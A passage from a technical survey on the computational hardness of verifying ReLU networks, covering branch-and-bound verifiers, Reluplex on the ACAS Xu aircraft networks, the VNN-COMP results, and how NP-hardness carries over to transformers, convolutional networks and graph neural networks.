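The proof is less convincing for a weight such as 1/3, whose rounded form uses all the digits the format allows. The proof updates the carries using one digit of the weight per step, but a digit of a product can depend on all the earlier digits of both factors. Multiplying through by the denominator, so that the automaton compares $3y$ with $x$, would keep the carries small, but the proof would then have to account separately for the rounding of the weight.

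Floating-point addition causes a different problem. Before a computer adds two numbers with different exponents, it must shift one of them to line up the digits. An automaton that reads both numbers together must remember as many digits as the length of the shift. If the exponent width is constant, so is the largest possible shift, and Alsmann and colleagues again obtain a PSPACE algorithm. If the exponent width is part of the input, there can be too many digits to store in polynomial memory. They leave open whether another method would avoid this, or whether the general floating-point problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

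## Can verifiers escape the worst case?

The hardness theorems describe the worst case, which may be rare in practice. Complete verifiers always answer correctly given enough time, and they try to avoid the worst case by ruling out many activation patterns at once. One can also accept approximate answers, hope that small random changes in the weights remove the hard cases, or let the verifier leave some queries unanswered.

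### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers use a method called branch and bound, which repeats four steps:

1. For each ReLU node, calculate an interval that contains every weighted sum the node can receive on the permitted inputs.
2. If the interval has no negative numbers, the node is always active, so replace it with the identity. If it has no positive numbers, replace the node with 0.
3. Use the intervals to bound the network's output. If the bounds rule out a forbidden output, this case is finished.
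4. Otherwise, pick a node that can still be either active or inactive, and return to step 1 for each of the two possibilities.

Verifiers also test individual inputs along the way and stop if one gives a forbidden output. Once every node in a case is decided, it becomes a linear program.

We can try this on the three-class network from the discussion of local robustness, with $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. Suppose $x_1$ lies between 0.45 and 0.65 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4. We want to prove that class A always scores higher than class B, which means $y_A-y_B=h_1-3h_2$ is always positive.

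**Interval bounds.** The first node's input, $x_1-x_2$, lies between 0.05 and 0.45, so the node is always active. The second node's input, $x_1+x_2-1$, lies between −0.35 and 0.05, so the node may be active or inactive and outputs at most 0.05. The difference $h_1-3h_2$ is therefore at least $0.05-3\times0.05=-0.1$, which is too low to prove the property. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which no single input can produce.

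**Linear bounds.** The CROWN method bounds each node by linear functions of the network's inputs, which preserves the connection between nodes. If a node's weighted sum $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the straight line $u(z-l)/(u-l)$ is never below $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. In this example, the line gives $h_2\le(x_1+x_2-0.65)/8$. The difference is then at least −0.025, which is closer but still not enough.

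Splitting handles the second node's two states separately. If the node is inactive, the difference is $x_1-x_2$, which is at least 0.05. If it is active, the difference is $3-2x_1-4x_2$, which is at least 0.1. The difference is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

With $k$ undecided nodes, the search checks at most $2^k$ cases. A network with 100,000 ReLU nodes needs at most 32,768 cases if 15 nodes are undecided, while a network with 300 ReLU nodes could need about $10^{18}$ if 60 are undecided. Network size matters less because it increases the time per case only polynomially. In practice, the search is often much shorter than $2^k$ cases, since each split narrows the intervals of other nodes and may decide them.

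According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the software behind the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, can process hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass on a graphics processor. In the worst case, though, hardware that is a thousand times faster can handle only ten more undecided nodes in the same time. Large networks also run into memory limits, since a single layer with 262,144 nodes and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 GB for its weights alone.

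### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex in 2017 on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers. Its five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side. The networks took up less than 3 MB and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB.

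Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs. It temporarily allows a node's output to differ from the value its input determines, repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits on a node only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the nodes was often enough to decide all the others. For 300 nodes, that reduces the worst case from $2^{300}$ cases to about $2^{30}$.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. In a test of eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex answered every query in at most 93 seconds. The optimisation program Gurobi quickly answered the three queries that did not require it to split, but ran out of time on the other five. Of four logic solvers, two answered two queries each and two answered none.

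Harder requirements took Reluplex hours or days:

| Requirement | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | proved for 41 networks, timeout for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| No "clear of conflict" in one type of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| "Strong right" if an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
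| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | timeout for 1 network | – |
| "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | violation found in 1 network | 11 hours |

The researchers also tested local robustness on one of these networks, so its size stayed the same while the permitted region grew. For one input, the proof took the following times:

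| Radius | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

A radius ten times larger made the proof about 2,400 times slower. This would be expected if the undecided nodes determine the running time, because a larger region leaves more nodes undecided. The running time also depends on where the region is. Around another input, the proof for radius 0.1 took only 863 seconds.

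Finding a violation can be quicker than proving that none exists. Reluplex took 24 seconds to find a violation within 0.05 of a third input, but 609 seconds to prove that there was none within 0.025.

### The verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered thirteen tools in 2026. The 2026 competition had 3,618 queries about 553 networks, and the organisers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost.

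The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The time limits below are averages, calculated from the total time allowed for each set of queries.

| Networks | Parameters | Effective inputs | Queries | Average limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 80 | under 30 seconds |
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
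| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 10 minutes |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

These figures describe what the tools had to attempt, not what they solved, but the time limit for the aircraft networks suggests how much expectations have changed. Reluplex needed more than two and a half hours per network for the first requirement in the earlier table, and a tool now has about two minutes per query.

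Direct evidence shows that complete verification can succeed on networks with millions of parameters. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* reports a complete proof, computed on two graphics processors, for a large CIFAR-100 network from the 2024 competition. The proof covers only a small region around an image, so it does not show that a verifier could check the same network on all images.

A correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. α,β-CROWN came first and Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck combines several known techniques with a branch-and-bound search that runs on a graphics processor.

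The organisers also had to deal with rounding. Earlier competitions had accepted violations that met the specification only approximately, so one tool could correctly prove a requirement while another received credit for a "violation" of it. In 2026, the input of a violation had to meet its specification exactly. If the output missed its specification by at most 0.0001, the tool still received points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a tool that had proved the opposite.

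### Approximate answers

A good estimate of the worst-case output may be enough for an engineer. But as explained earlier, the problem remains NP-hard even with a small fixed tolerance, and Bournez and colleagues proved that even estimates with much larger errors are hard to obtain.

Their proof uses MAX-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible. If each clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight combinations of values makes a clause false. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be satisfied completely from those in which no assignment satisfies more than slightly over seven eighths of the clauses.

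Bournez and colleagues transfer this gap to their networks of width 4, which take one number as input and count the false clauses. For a formula with 1,000 clauses, the smallest output is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and almost 125 if it belongs to the other group. A polynomial-time algorithm that always estimated this minimum to within 60 would distinguish the two groups, so none exists unless P = NP.

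Inputs that do not encode an assignment could break this argument if they gave a low output. The researchers therefore multiply the result of the fractal gadget, which detects such inputs, by the number of clauses. The output then always lies between 0 and 2,000, so even an error of 3% of this range is not achievable in general.

The result also applies to estimating how close a classifier comes to changing its label. If one class's score is the network's output and the other's is always 0, the smallest difference between the scores is the network's smallest output.

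These networks are deep, and tiny changes in their input can have enormous effects. The next construction shows that estimates are no easier for shallower networks with moderate weights.

### Small random changes to the weights

The networks in hardness proofs have carefully chosen weights. If the difficulty depended on exact values such as ½, a little noise might remove it. Similarly, the simplex method can be very slow on specially constructed linear programs but is fast on average after small random changes to their numbers. Smoothed analysis studies this effect by letting an adversary choose the instance and then averaging the running time over the noise.

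Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, applies it to networks. Each weight or bias $q$ becomes

$$q+\sigma Z,$$

where $Z$ is an independent standard normal random number and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The result is then rounded to a fixed number of binary places and limited to the range from −2 to 2. The permitted inputs and the output threshold stay the same.

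Soltanalian proved that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network at $\sigma=2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005). BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third, and most complexity theorists believe that it does not contain NP. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer, at most three incoming connections per hidden node, and starting weights between −1 and 1.

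The proof again starts from MAX-3SAT. For a clause with literal values $l_1,l_2,l_3$, the network computes

$$\tfrac23\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathrm{ReLU}(l_j-½)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{l_1+l_2+l_3-1}{3}\Big).$$

If one literal is true, the first part is ⅓ and the second is 0. Each additional true literal adds ⅓ to both parts, so the difference remains ⅓. If all three literals are false, the difference is 0. The network sums these differences over all clauses. Rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers this total, so the largest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy.

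The gap in MAX-3SAT protects the answer from noise. Suppose a formula has 6,000 clauses. If it is satisfiable, the largest output is 2,000. Soltanalian compares this case with formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false, so the largest output is at most 1,800. The threshold is 1,900, so noise can change the answer only if it shifts the output by at least 100.

The noise affects every weight and bias in the network, up to 84,004 in all. Soltanalian bounds how much the noise in each one can change the output, then adds up the bounds. For 6,000 clauses, the total averages about 54 and is very unlikely to reach 100, because the independent random errors tend to average out. For $m$ clauses, the probability that the noise changes the answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$.

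An ordinary reduction from 3SAT would not be enough here, because an unsatisfiable formula might have an assignment that makes only one clause false, leaving a gap of ⅓ however many weights there were. Soltanalian shows the difference this makes by combining up to 128 copies of a small network. The noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time stayed near 0.0011 when every copy contributed to the gap, but fell to 0.0000085 when only one did.

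A verifier that was fast on average would therefore give a fast randomised test for satisfiability. We could build the network for a formula, add noise, and run the verifier for 100 times its expected running time. It would finish with at least 99% probability, and its answer would almost always be correct for the original formula.

The theorem leaves open whether much stronger noise would help. But stronger noise may also change whether the network is safe, and a fast answer about the noisy network would then be of little use for verifying the original.

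The same construction shows that even approximating the largest output of a shallow network is hard. An algorithm that always estimated this output to within 5% could distinguish 2,000 from 1,800, so no such algorithm runs in polynomial time unless P = NP.

### Incomplete methods

An incomplete verifier can run in polynomial time because it may return "unknown". Interval bounds and CROWN without splitting are incomplete. Apart from possible rounding errors, they never certify an unsafe network, but they may fail to certify a safe one, as in the example above.

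A better polynomial-time method for calculating bounds can reduce the number of unknown answers, but it cannot eliminate them unless P = NP, because a method that left none would be a complete verifier. Soltanalian's construction also implies that some of these bounds must be quite loose unless P = NP. If a polynomial-time method always gave an upper bound less than 11% above the true maximum, its bound would be below 2,000 for every formula in the second group and at least 2,000 for every satisfiable one, so it would distinguish the two groups.

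Bounds tend to get looser with depth because each layer adds to the errors of the previous ones. The *Scaling* paper compared CROWN with a version that used interval bounds for some of the hidden nodes. In networks with 256 nodes per layer, the two methods gave almost identical output bounds with two layers, but the bounds differed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

Incomplete methods can still be useful. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple in the 2026 competition. It searches for a violation, then tries CROWN and an optimised version of it, and answers "unknown" if neither works. SuperSimple came ninth of thirteen, ahead of some tools that do split. It ranked that high partly because it attempted every set of queries and other tools did not, so the ranking does not show that splitting is unnecessary.

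Some tools give a weaker guarantee instead. NNV, which came fifth, has an option that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from a sample of inputs and can declare a network safe when it finds no violation. It can therefore pass an unsafe network, which a sound verifier cannot do even if it is incomplete.

### Networks that come from training

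None of these theorems applies specifically to networks trained on real data. The hard networks encode logical formulas, and random noise leaves them close to those encodings. Training might produce networks with few undecided nodes on the regions that matter, or with safety margins large enough for simple bounds to work, but it might also produce hard networks. Soltanalian explicitly leaves open whether margins created by training could make verification fast.

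Engineers can also train a network to be easy to verify. One approach calculates bounds during training and penalises the network when they are too loose to prove robustness. Verification then takes less work, although the network may become less accurate. The hardness theorems do not rule this out, because the engineer chooses the weights and can discard a network that is difficult to verify.

Such training does not guarantee that verification will be easy. The 2026 competition included a set of 60 queries called "challenging certified training", with an average time limit of six minutes per query. A theorem about these networks would have to describe which weights training produces, and the reductions from 3SAT involve no training.

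## When does the hardness carry over to a larger model?

Every layer of a transformer contains a feedforward network, and Alsmann and colleagues name transformers as an example when they explain why verifying feedforward networks matters. Verifying a larger model that contains a feedforward network is often at least as hard as REACH, but such a model can also be easy to verify.

### The transfer principle

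The hardness carries over if a polynomial-time procedure can rewrite every feedforward instance of REACH as a question about the larger model with the same answer. Such a procedure is a reduction from REACH, so the larger problem is NP-hard. It is enough for the procedure to work on one NP-hard family, such as the networks with one hidden layer that encode 3SAT formulas.

The rewriting has three conditions:

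1. Permitted weights can make the other parts of the model neutral, so that they pass numbers on unchanged or change them in a harmless way.
2. The inputs that the question leaves free reach the embedded network and take all the values that the hard instances need.
3. The larger model has polynomial size.

Any of the three can fail. Suppose a safety device limits a controller's output to between −1 and 1, and we ask whether the output can exceed 2. The answer is no for every controller, because no choice of weights removes the device. If a sensor passes only two numbers to a network with one hidden layer, we can answer the reachability question in polynomial time by dividing the input plane into regions.

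Size matters because a model can be very expressive and still easy to verify. A truth table can represent any 3SAT formula, and a single pass over it is enough to check whether any row is true. But the table has $2^n$ rows for $n$ variables, so a polynomial-time reduction cannot construct it.

Hardness carries over from a smaller class of models to a larger one that contains it, while upper bounds carry over only from the larger class to the smaller. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, point out that their impossibility results extend only to models at least as expressive as theirs, and their positive results only to models at most as expressive. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, apply the same reasoning to transformers. Encoder-decoder models include encoder-only models, so every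 lower bound for encoder-only models also holds for encoder-decoder models.

The proof that REACH is in NP doesn't cover transformers. It works because, once we know which ReLU nodes are active, the remaining problem is a linear program. A transformer also multiplies input-dependent numbers together and applies the exponential function to some of them, so the remaining problem is usually not linear.

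### What a transformer layer computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. The original model turns each input token into a vector, adds a second vector that depends on the token's position, and passes the results through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

The attention part moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key, divided by a constant, is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

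$$\text{weight}_j=\frac{e^{\text{score}_j}}{\sum_k e^{\text{score}_k}}.$$

The output at a position is the average of all the values with these weights.

The feedforward block then processes each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2.$$

Each part has a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output. Layer normalisation follows, but we leave it out at first.

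We derive the two constructions below ourselves instead of taking them from a paper, so we show every step.

### Free numbers in one vector

Suppose the vector at one position can vary continuously. This is a natural assumption for images, where the vectors come from pixel values. Given a 3SAT formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, we use vectors with $n+1$ coordinates. The vector at that position is $(x_1,\dots,x_n,0)$, where each $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The last coordinate is spare.

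1. Set the value matrix to zero. Attention then outputs the zero vector, whatever the queries and keys are.
2. The residual connection adds this zero vector to the input, so $(x_1,\dots,x_n,0)$ reaches the feedforward block unchanged.
3. Choose $W_1$ and $b_1$ so that the block's hidden nodes are the $2n+m$ nodes of the one-hidden-layer network: $\mathrm{ReLU}(½-x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-½)$ for each variable, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-l_{j1}-l_{j2}-l_{j3})$ for each clause.
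4. Choose $W_2$ to add the variable nodes, subtract the clause nodes, and write the result $y$ to the spare coordinate. All other rows of $W_2$ are zero, and so is $b_2$.
5. The second residual connection gives $(x_1,\dots,x_n,y)$.

We ask whether the last coordinate can reach $n/2$. As before, this is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For the earlier four-variable formula, $(0,1,0,1,0)$ becomes $(0,1,0,1,2)$ and meets the target of 2. The input $(0,1,0,0,0)$, which makes the first clause false, becomes $(0,1,0,0,1)$.

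The reduction takes polynomial time, so reachability is NP-hard for transformers with a free vector, even with a single layer. Tokens at other positions make no difference because their values are zero.

The construction still works under ordinary design rules. The original transformer has 512 coordinates and 2,048 hidden nodes in each feedforward block, a ratio of one to four. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 600 hidden nodes, so the same ratio requires 150 coordinates. We use 101 and set the other 49 to zero. For a deeper model, we set the value matrices, $W_2$ and $b_2$ to zero in every additional layer, so the residual connections pass the vector through unchanged. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) also extends a two-layer construction to deeper models by making the additional layers compute the identity.

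Robustness questions usually allow only a small change to a given vector. If each coordinate $a_i$ may differ from $\bar a_i$ by at most 0.01, the block can replace $x_i$ with $50(a_i-\bar a_i)+½$, which ranges from 0 to 1, as the hard instances require. The spare coordinate may also vary by 0.01 around zero. If every clause has three different variables, the output for an unsatisfiable formula stays at least 1 below $n/2$, so this variation cannot raise it to the target.

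The same gap extends the hardness result to blocks that use GELU or SiLU. With rescaled weights, these functions approximate ReLU closely enough that an output threshold of $n/2-½$ separates the two cases. Some feedforward blocks also multiply each activation by a second linear function of the vector. That function can be chosen to return a coordinate that always equals 1, which leaves the activation unchanged.

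### Free tokens in a sequence

A language model's inputs are tokens from a finite list, so its first-layer vectors cannot vary continuously. The problem is still NP-hard if enough tokens are free. Suppose the input has $n$ positions, each with the token 0 or 1. The token $b_i$ at position $i$ is the truth value of $X_i$.

The vectors have $3n+2$ coordinates: one for the token, $n$ for the position, $n$ for collecting the bits, $n$ for averages, and one for the output. At position $i$, the token coordinate is $b_i$, the $i$-th position coordinate $p_i$ is 1, and every other coordinate is 0. We may use such position vectors if the model learns them. Vaswani and colleagues tried learned position vectors and found that they worked about as well as their fixed ones.

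**First layer.** The value matrix is zero, so attention does nothing. The feedforward block has $n$ hidden nodes, and node $k$ computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b+p_k-1),$$

where $b$ is the token coordinate. At position $i$, the coordinate $p_k$ is 1 only for $k=i$. Node $i$ therefore outputs $b_i$, and every other node outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i-1)=0$. The block writes these results to the collecting coordinates, so the bit from position $i$ is now in the $i$-th of them. The input vectors could not have done this alone, because each is a token vector plus a position vector, and the token vector is the same at every position.

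In the second layer's attention, the query and key matrices are zero, so every score is 0 and softmax gives every position the weight $1/n$. The value matrix copies the collecting coordinates to the averaging coordinates. Bit $k$ appears only at position $k$, so the averages at every position are $b_1/n,\dots,b_n/n$.

In the second layer's feedforward block, multiplying the averages by $n$ recovers the bits. The block has one hidden node per clause, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-l_{j1}-l_{j2}-l_{j3})$, which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The block writes the negative of the sum of these nodes to the output coordinate. The inputs are already 0 or 1, so the construction needs no gadget to exclude fractions.

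The output is 0 if the tokens satisfy the formula and at most −1 if they don't. So some sequence gives an output of 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

We can trace the clause $X_1\vee\neg X_2\vee X_3$ with $n=3$. If $w_1,w_2,w_3$ are the averages, its node computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-3w_1-(1-3w_2)-3w_3\big)=\mathrm{ReLU}(3w_2-3w_1-3w_3).$$

| Stage | Tokens 0, 1, 0 | Tokens 1, 1, 0 |
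|---|---|---|
| Collected at position 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Collected at position 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Collected at position 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Averages | (0, ⅓, 0) | (⅓, ⅓, 0) |
| Averages times 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Clause node | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 |
| Output | −1 | 0 |

The first sequence makes all three literals false. The second makes $X_1$ true.

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) uses the same devices to build one transformer that decides whether a string has an odd number of ones and another that decides whether it starts with a one. Zero queries and keys make attention average over positions, zero values switch attention off, and a feedforward block tests a token and its position together. Chiang and Cholak implemented both models, which classified random strings of up to 1,000 symbols perfectly.

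The construction also works for models that generate text. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so we ask about the output at the last position, which can attend to all $n$ positions. To avoid rounding $1/n$, we can add unused variables until $n$ is a power of two, so that binary arithmetic can store $1/n$ exactly. This needs more bits as $n$ grows, so the construction does not cover transformers whose number format stays fixed as the input gets longer.

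Attention is switched off in the first construction and computes a plain average in the second. The difficulty comes from the feedforward blocks, so a better method for analysing attention cannot by itself make complete verification of transformers fast in the worst case. Trained transformers use attention in more complicated ways, which may make them easier or harder to verify than these constructions.

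### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation is harder to neutralise than attention, because no choice of weights turns it off. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) defines it coordinate by coordinate as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\bar x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\varepsilon}}+\beta_i.$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. We set every $\gamma_i$ to 1 and every $\beta_i$ to 0, so normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by a positive number.

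Chiang and Cholak avoid the subtraction by storing the negative of every coordinate alongside it, so that the mean is always zero. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) doubles its vectors in the same way. The division remains, and fixed weights cannot undo it because the divisor depends on the input. However, it is harmless in a network without biases, because for any positive $s$

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(sz)=s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

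Scaling the input then only scales the output, and the sign of the output stays the same.

The construction with a free vector uses the biases ½ and 1. We replace them with weights on a new coordinate $t$ that starts at 1, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(½-x_i)$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(½t-x_i)$. One more hidden node computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$, which lets the block write $y-\frac n2t$ to the spare coordinate instead of $y$. Normalisation turns this into a positive multiple of $y-\frac n2$, so we ask whether the spare coordinate can be at least 0. In the four-variable example, the satisfying input gives 0. The input $(0,1,0,0)$ gives −1 without normalisation and about −1.41 with it.

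The order of operations makes no difference here. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) describes the original order, in which normalisation comes after the residual connection. In the common alternative, normalisation comes before each part of the layer, and the spare coordinate is again a positive multiple of $y-\frac n2$.

The construction with free tokens needs one further change. Attention averages vectors from different positions, and normalisation could scale a position with token 1 differently from a position with token 0. We prevent this by storing every bit together with its complement. One coordinate, $t_0$, is 1 for the token 0, and another, $t_1$, is 1 for the token 1. The first block computes

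$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p_k-t_0)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{ReLU}(p_k-t_1).$$

At position $i$, these give $b_i$ and $1-b_i$ for $k=i$, and 0 for every other $k$. Each vector now contains the same number of ones whatever its token, so normalisation scales all positions equally. After attention, $n$ of the $2n$ averages are nonzero, all of the same size, so the scaling still doesn't depend on the tokens.

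The second block needs no biases either. It reads $X_k$ from the average of the bit and $\neg X_k$ from the average of the complement, and uses $t_0+t_1$ as the constant 1:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(t_0+t_1-n(l_{j1}+l_{j2}+l_{j3})\big),$$

where each literal $l$ now stands for an average. The output is 0 if every clause is true and negative otherwise. If normalisation comes before each part of the layer, the factor $n$ may have to be larger. This causes no problems, because a true literal only has to push the node's input to zero or below.

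Papers about what transformers can compute often leave out normalisation at first and add it later. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), for example, omits it from most of its constructions and notes that small changes keep it from affecting the results.

### When trying every input is enough

Suppose we fix every token of a prompt except one and ask whether some choice for that token leads to a forbidden output. We can find out by running the model once for each token in its vocabulary, which would take about 37,000 runs for Vaswani and colleagues' English–German translation model. The search takes polynomial time even if the vocabulary grows, because the model's description includes a vector for every token.

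The feedforward blocks may still encode a 3SAT formula with 500 variables. But they receive only the vectors that those 37,000 inputs produce, so the second condition of the transfer principle fails. REACH is hard because the embedded network has many possible inputs, and almost none of them can occur here.

With two free tokens, there are about 1.4 billion combinations, and with ten, about $5\times10^{45}$. For any fixed number of free tokens, trying every combination still takes polynomial time, though it may be impractical. The problem becomes NP-hard when the number of free tokens can grow, even with only two choices per position, as the construction above shows.

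For the same reason, a feedforward block can have a violation that never occurs in the full model. Suppose a verifier finds that a block gives a forbidden output on the vector $(½,½)$. If the rest of the model can only give the block $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ or $(1,1)$, this is a false alarm. But a proof that the block is safe on the whole square $[0,1]^2$ also covers those four vectors.

### Convolutional networks

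A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Sälzer and Lange note that reachability for these networks is NP-complete, because their layers still consist of nodes with piecewise linear activation functions.

In this case the upper bound carries over because a convolutional network is a feedforward network whose weight matrices contain many zeros and repeat the same few numbers. Many convolutional networks also have pooling layers, which may take the largest of several neighbouring values. ReLU nodes can compute this maximum, as in the max network. We can therefore write the convolutional network as an ordinary feedforward network of polynomial size and use an activation pattern as the witness.

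The lower bound requires the opposite translation, which is possible even with shared weights if each position may hold many numbers, called channels. A convolution that covers only one position is an ordinary layer applied to that position's channels, so an image with a single position and $n$ channels can encode a formula directly. Vaswani and colleagues remark that the transformer's feedforward block amounts to two such convolutions.

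Suppose instead that each position starts with one number and each convolution covers only three neighbouring positions. The formula's variables are then spread across the image, and a clause may involve distant ones. We can bring them together by adding one channel per layer. In a row of $n$ pixels, let layer $r$ copy the channel that the previous layer added from the position on the right:

$$c_0(p)=x_p,\qquad c_r(p)=c_{r-1}(p+1)=x_{p+r}.$$

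After $n-1$ layers, the first position holds all $n$ pixels in its channels, one for each variable of the formula. Two more convolutions with kernel size 1 can then compute the one-hidden-layer network. We ask only about the output at the first position. The network is deeper than before, but its size is still polynomial.

### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks take as input a graph with a vector at every node, which might represent a molecule or a social network. In each layer, every node adds up its neighbours' vectors. A feedforward network then combines this sum with the node's own vector to give the node's new vector. A node classifier bases its answer on one chosen node. A graph classifier adds up the vectors of all nodes at the end and applies one more feedforward network.

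The transfer principle immediately gives NP-hardness for node classifiers. If the weights on the neighbours' sum are zero, the chosen node's own vector goes through an ordinary feedforward network and the rest of the graph has no effect.

Some of these problems are much harder than any problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange proved that no algorithm decides reachability for graph classifiers if the input graph can be arbitrarily large. The feedforward networks inside these classifiers still use only ReLU, but the unknown input is now an entire graph.

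Sälzer and Lange start from Post's correspondence problem. Given a set of tiles, each with one word on top and another below, the problem is to decide whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, has the same text on top as below. For example, a tile with "a" above "ab", followed by one with "ba" above "a", gives "aba" in both rows. No algorithm solves this problem for every set of tiles. Sälzer and Lange describe a proposed solution as a graph and construct a classifier that compares each node with its neighbours and can output 0 exactly when a solution exists. The proof only needs graphs whose nodes have at most four neighbours.

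For node classifiers, by contrast, a limit on the number of neighbours makes the problem decidable. After three layers, a node's vector depends only on nodes at most three steps away. If no node has more than four neighbours, there are at most $1+4+12+36=53$ such nodes, which can be connected in only finitely many ways. For each way, the calculation is one feedforward network, so an algorithm can solve the resulting instances of REACH one by one. Without the limit, the problem is undecidable again if a specification can require some node to be connected to all the others.

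Rounded arithmetic makes the problem decidable, but it remains hard. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) covers networks with global readout, where every layer also gives each node the sum over the entire graph. The table compares its results with those of *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025). In both papers, the question is whether some graph leads to a given answer.

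| Quantised graph network | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Without global readout | PSPACE-complete |
| With global readout | NEXPTIME-complete |
| With global readout and a limit on the number of nodes | NP-complete |

Global readout makes little difference to the computation needed to run a network. Chernobrovkin and colleagues point out that a second set of edges connecting every pair of nodes can replace it. Global readout matters for verification because the search covers all graphs, and the second set must connect every pair of nodes in each one. This requirement raises the problem's complexity from PSPACE to NEXPTIME.

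### Networks in a loop

A feedforward network runs once, but a controller runs again and again. Its command changes the state of a vehicle, and the new state is its next input. Suppose a ReLU network $N$ describes one complete step, including the vehicle's motion. The state then develops according to

$$x_{k+1}=N(x_k).$$

The safety question is whether some permitted starting state leads to a forbidden state within $T$ steps. As Bournez and colleagues showed, its complexity depends on how the instance specifies $T$, even if $N$ has only four nodes per layer:

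- If the instance gives $T$ in unary, with one symbol per step, the problem is NP-complete.
- If it gives $T$ in binary, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.
- If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

If the step limit $T$ is written in unary, we can chain $T$ copies of the network into a single feedforward network. For example, a network with 300 ReLU nodes that runs for 1,000 steps becomes one with 300,000 ReLU nodes. This larger network has polynomial size, so the proof of membership in NP still works.

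A limit of a million steps takes only 20 bits to write in binary. The unrolled network can therefore be exponentially larger than the instance, and so can its activation pattern. Such a pattern can serve as a witness for membership in NEXPTIME, but it is too long to be one for NP.

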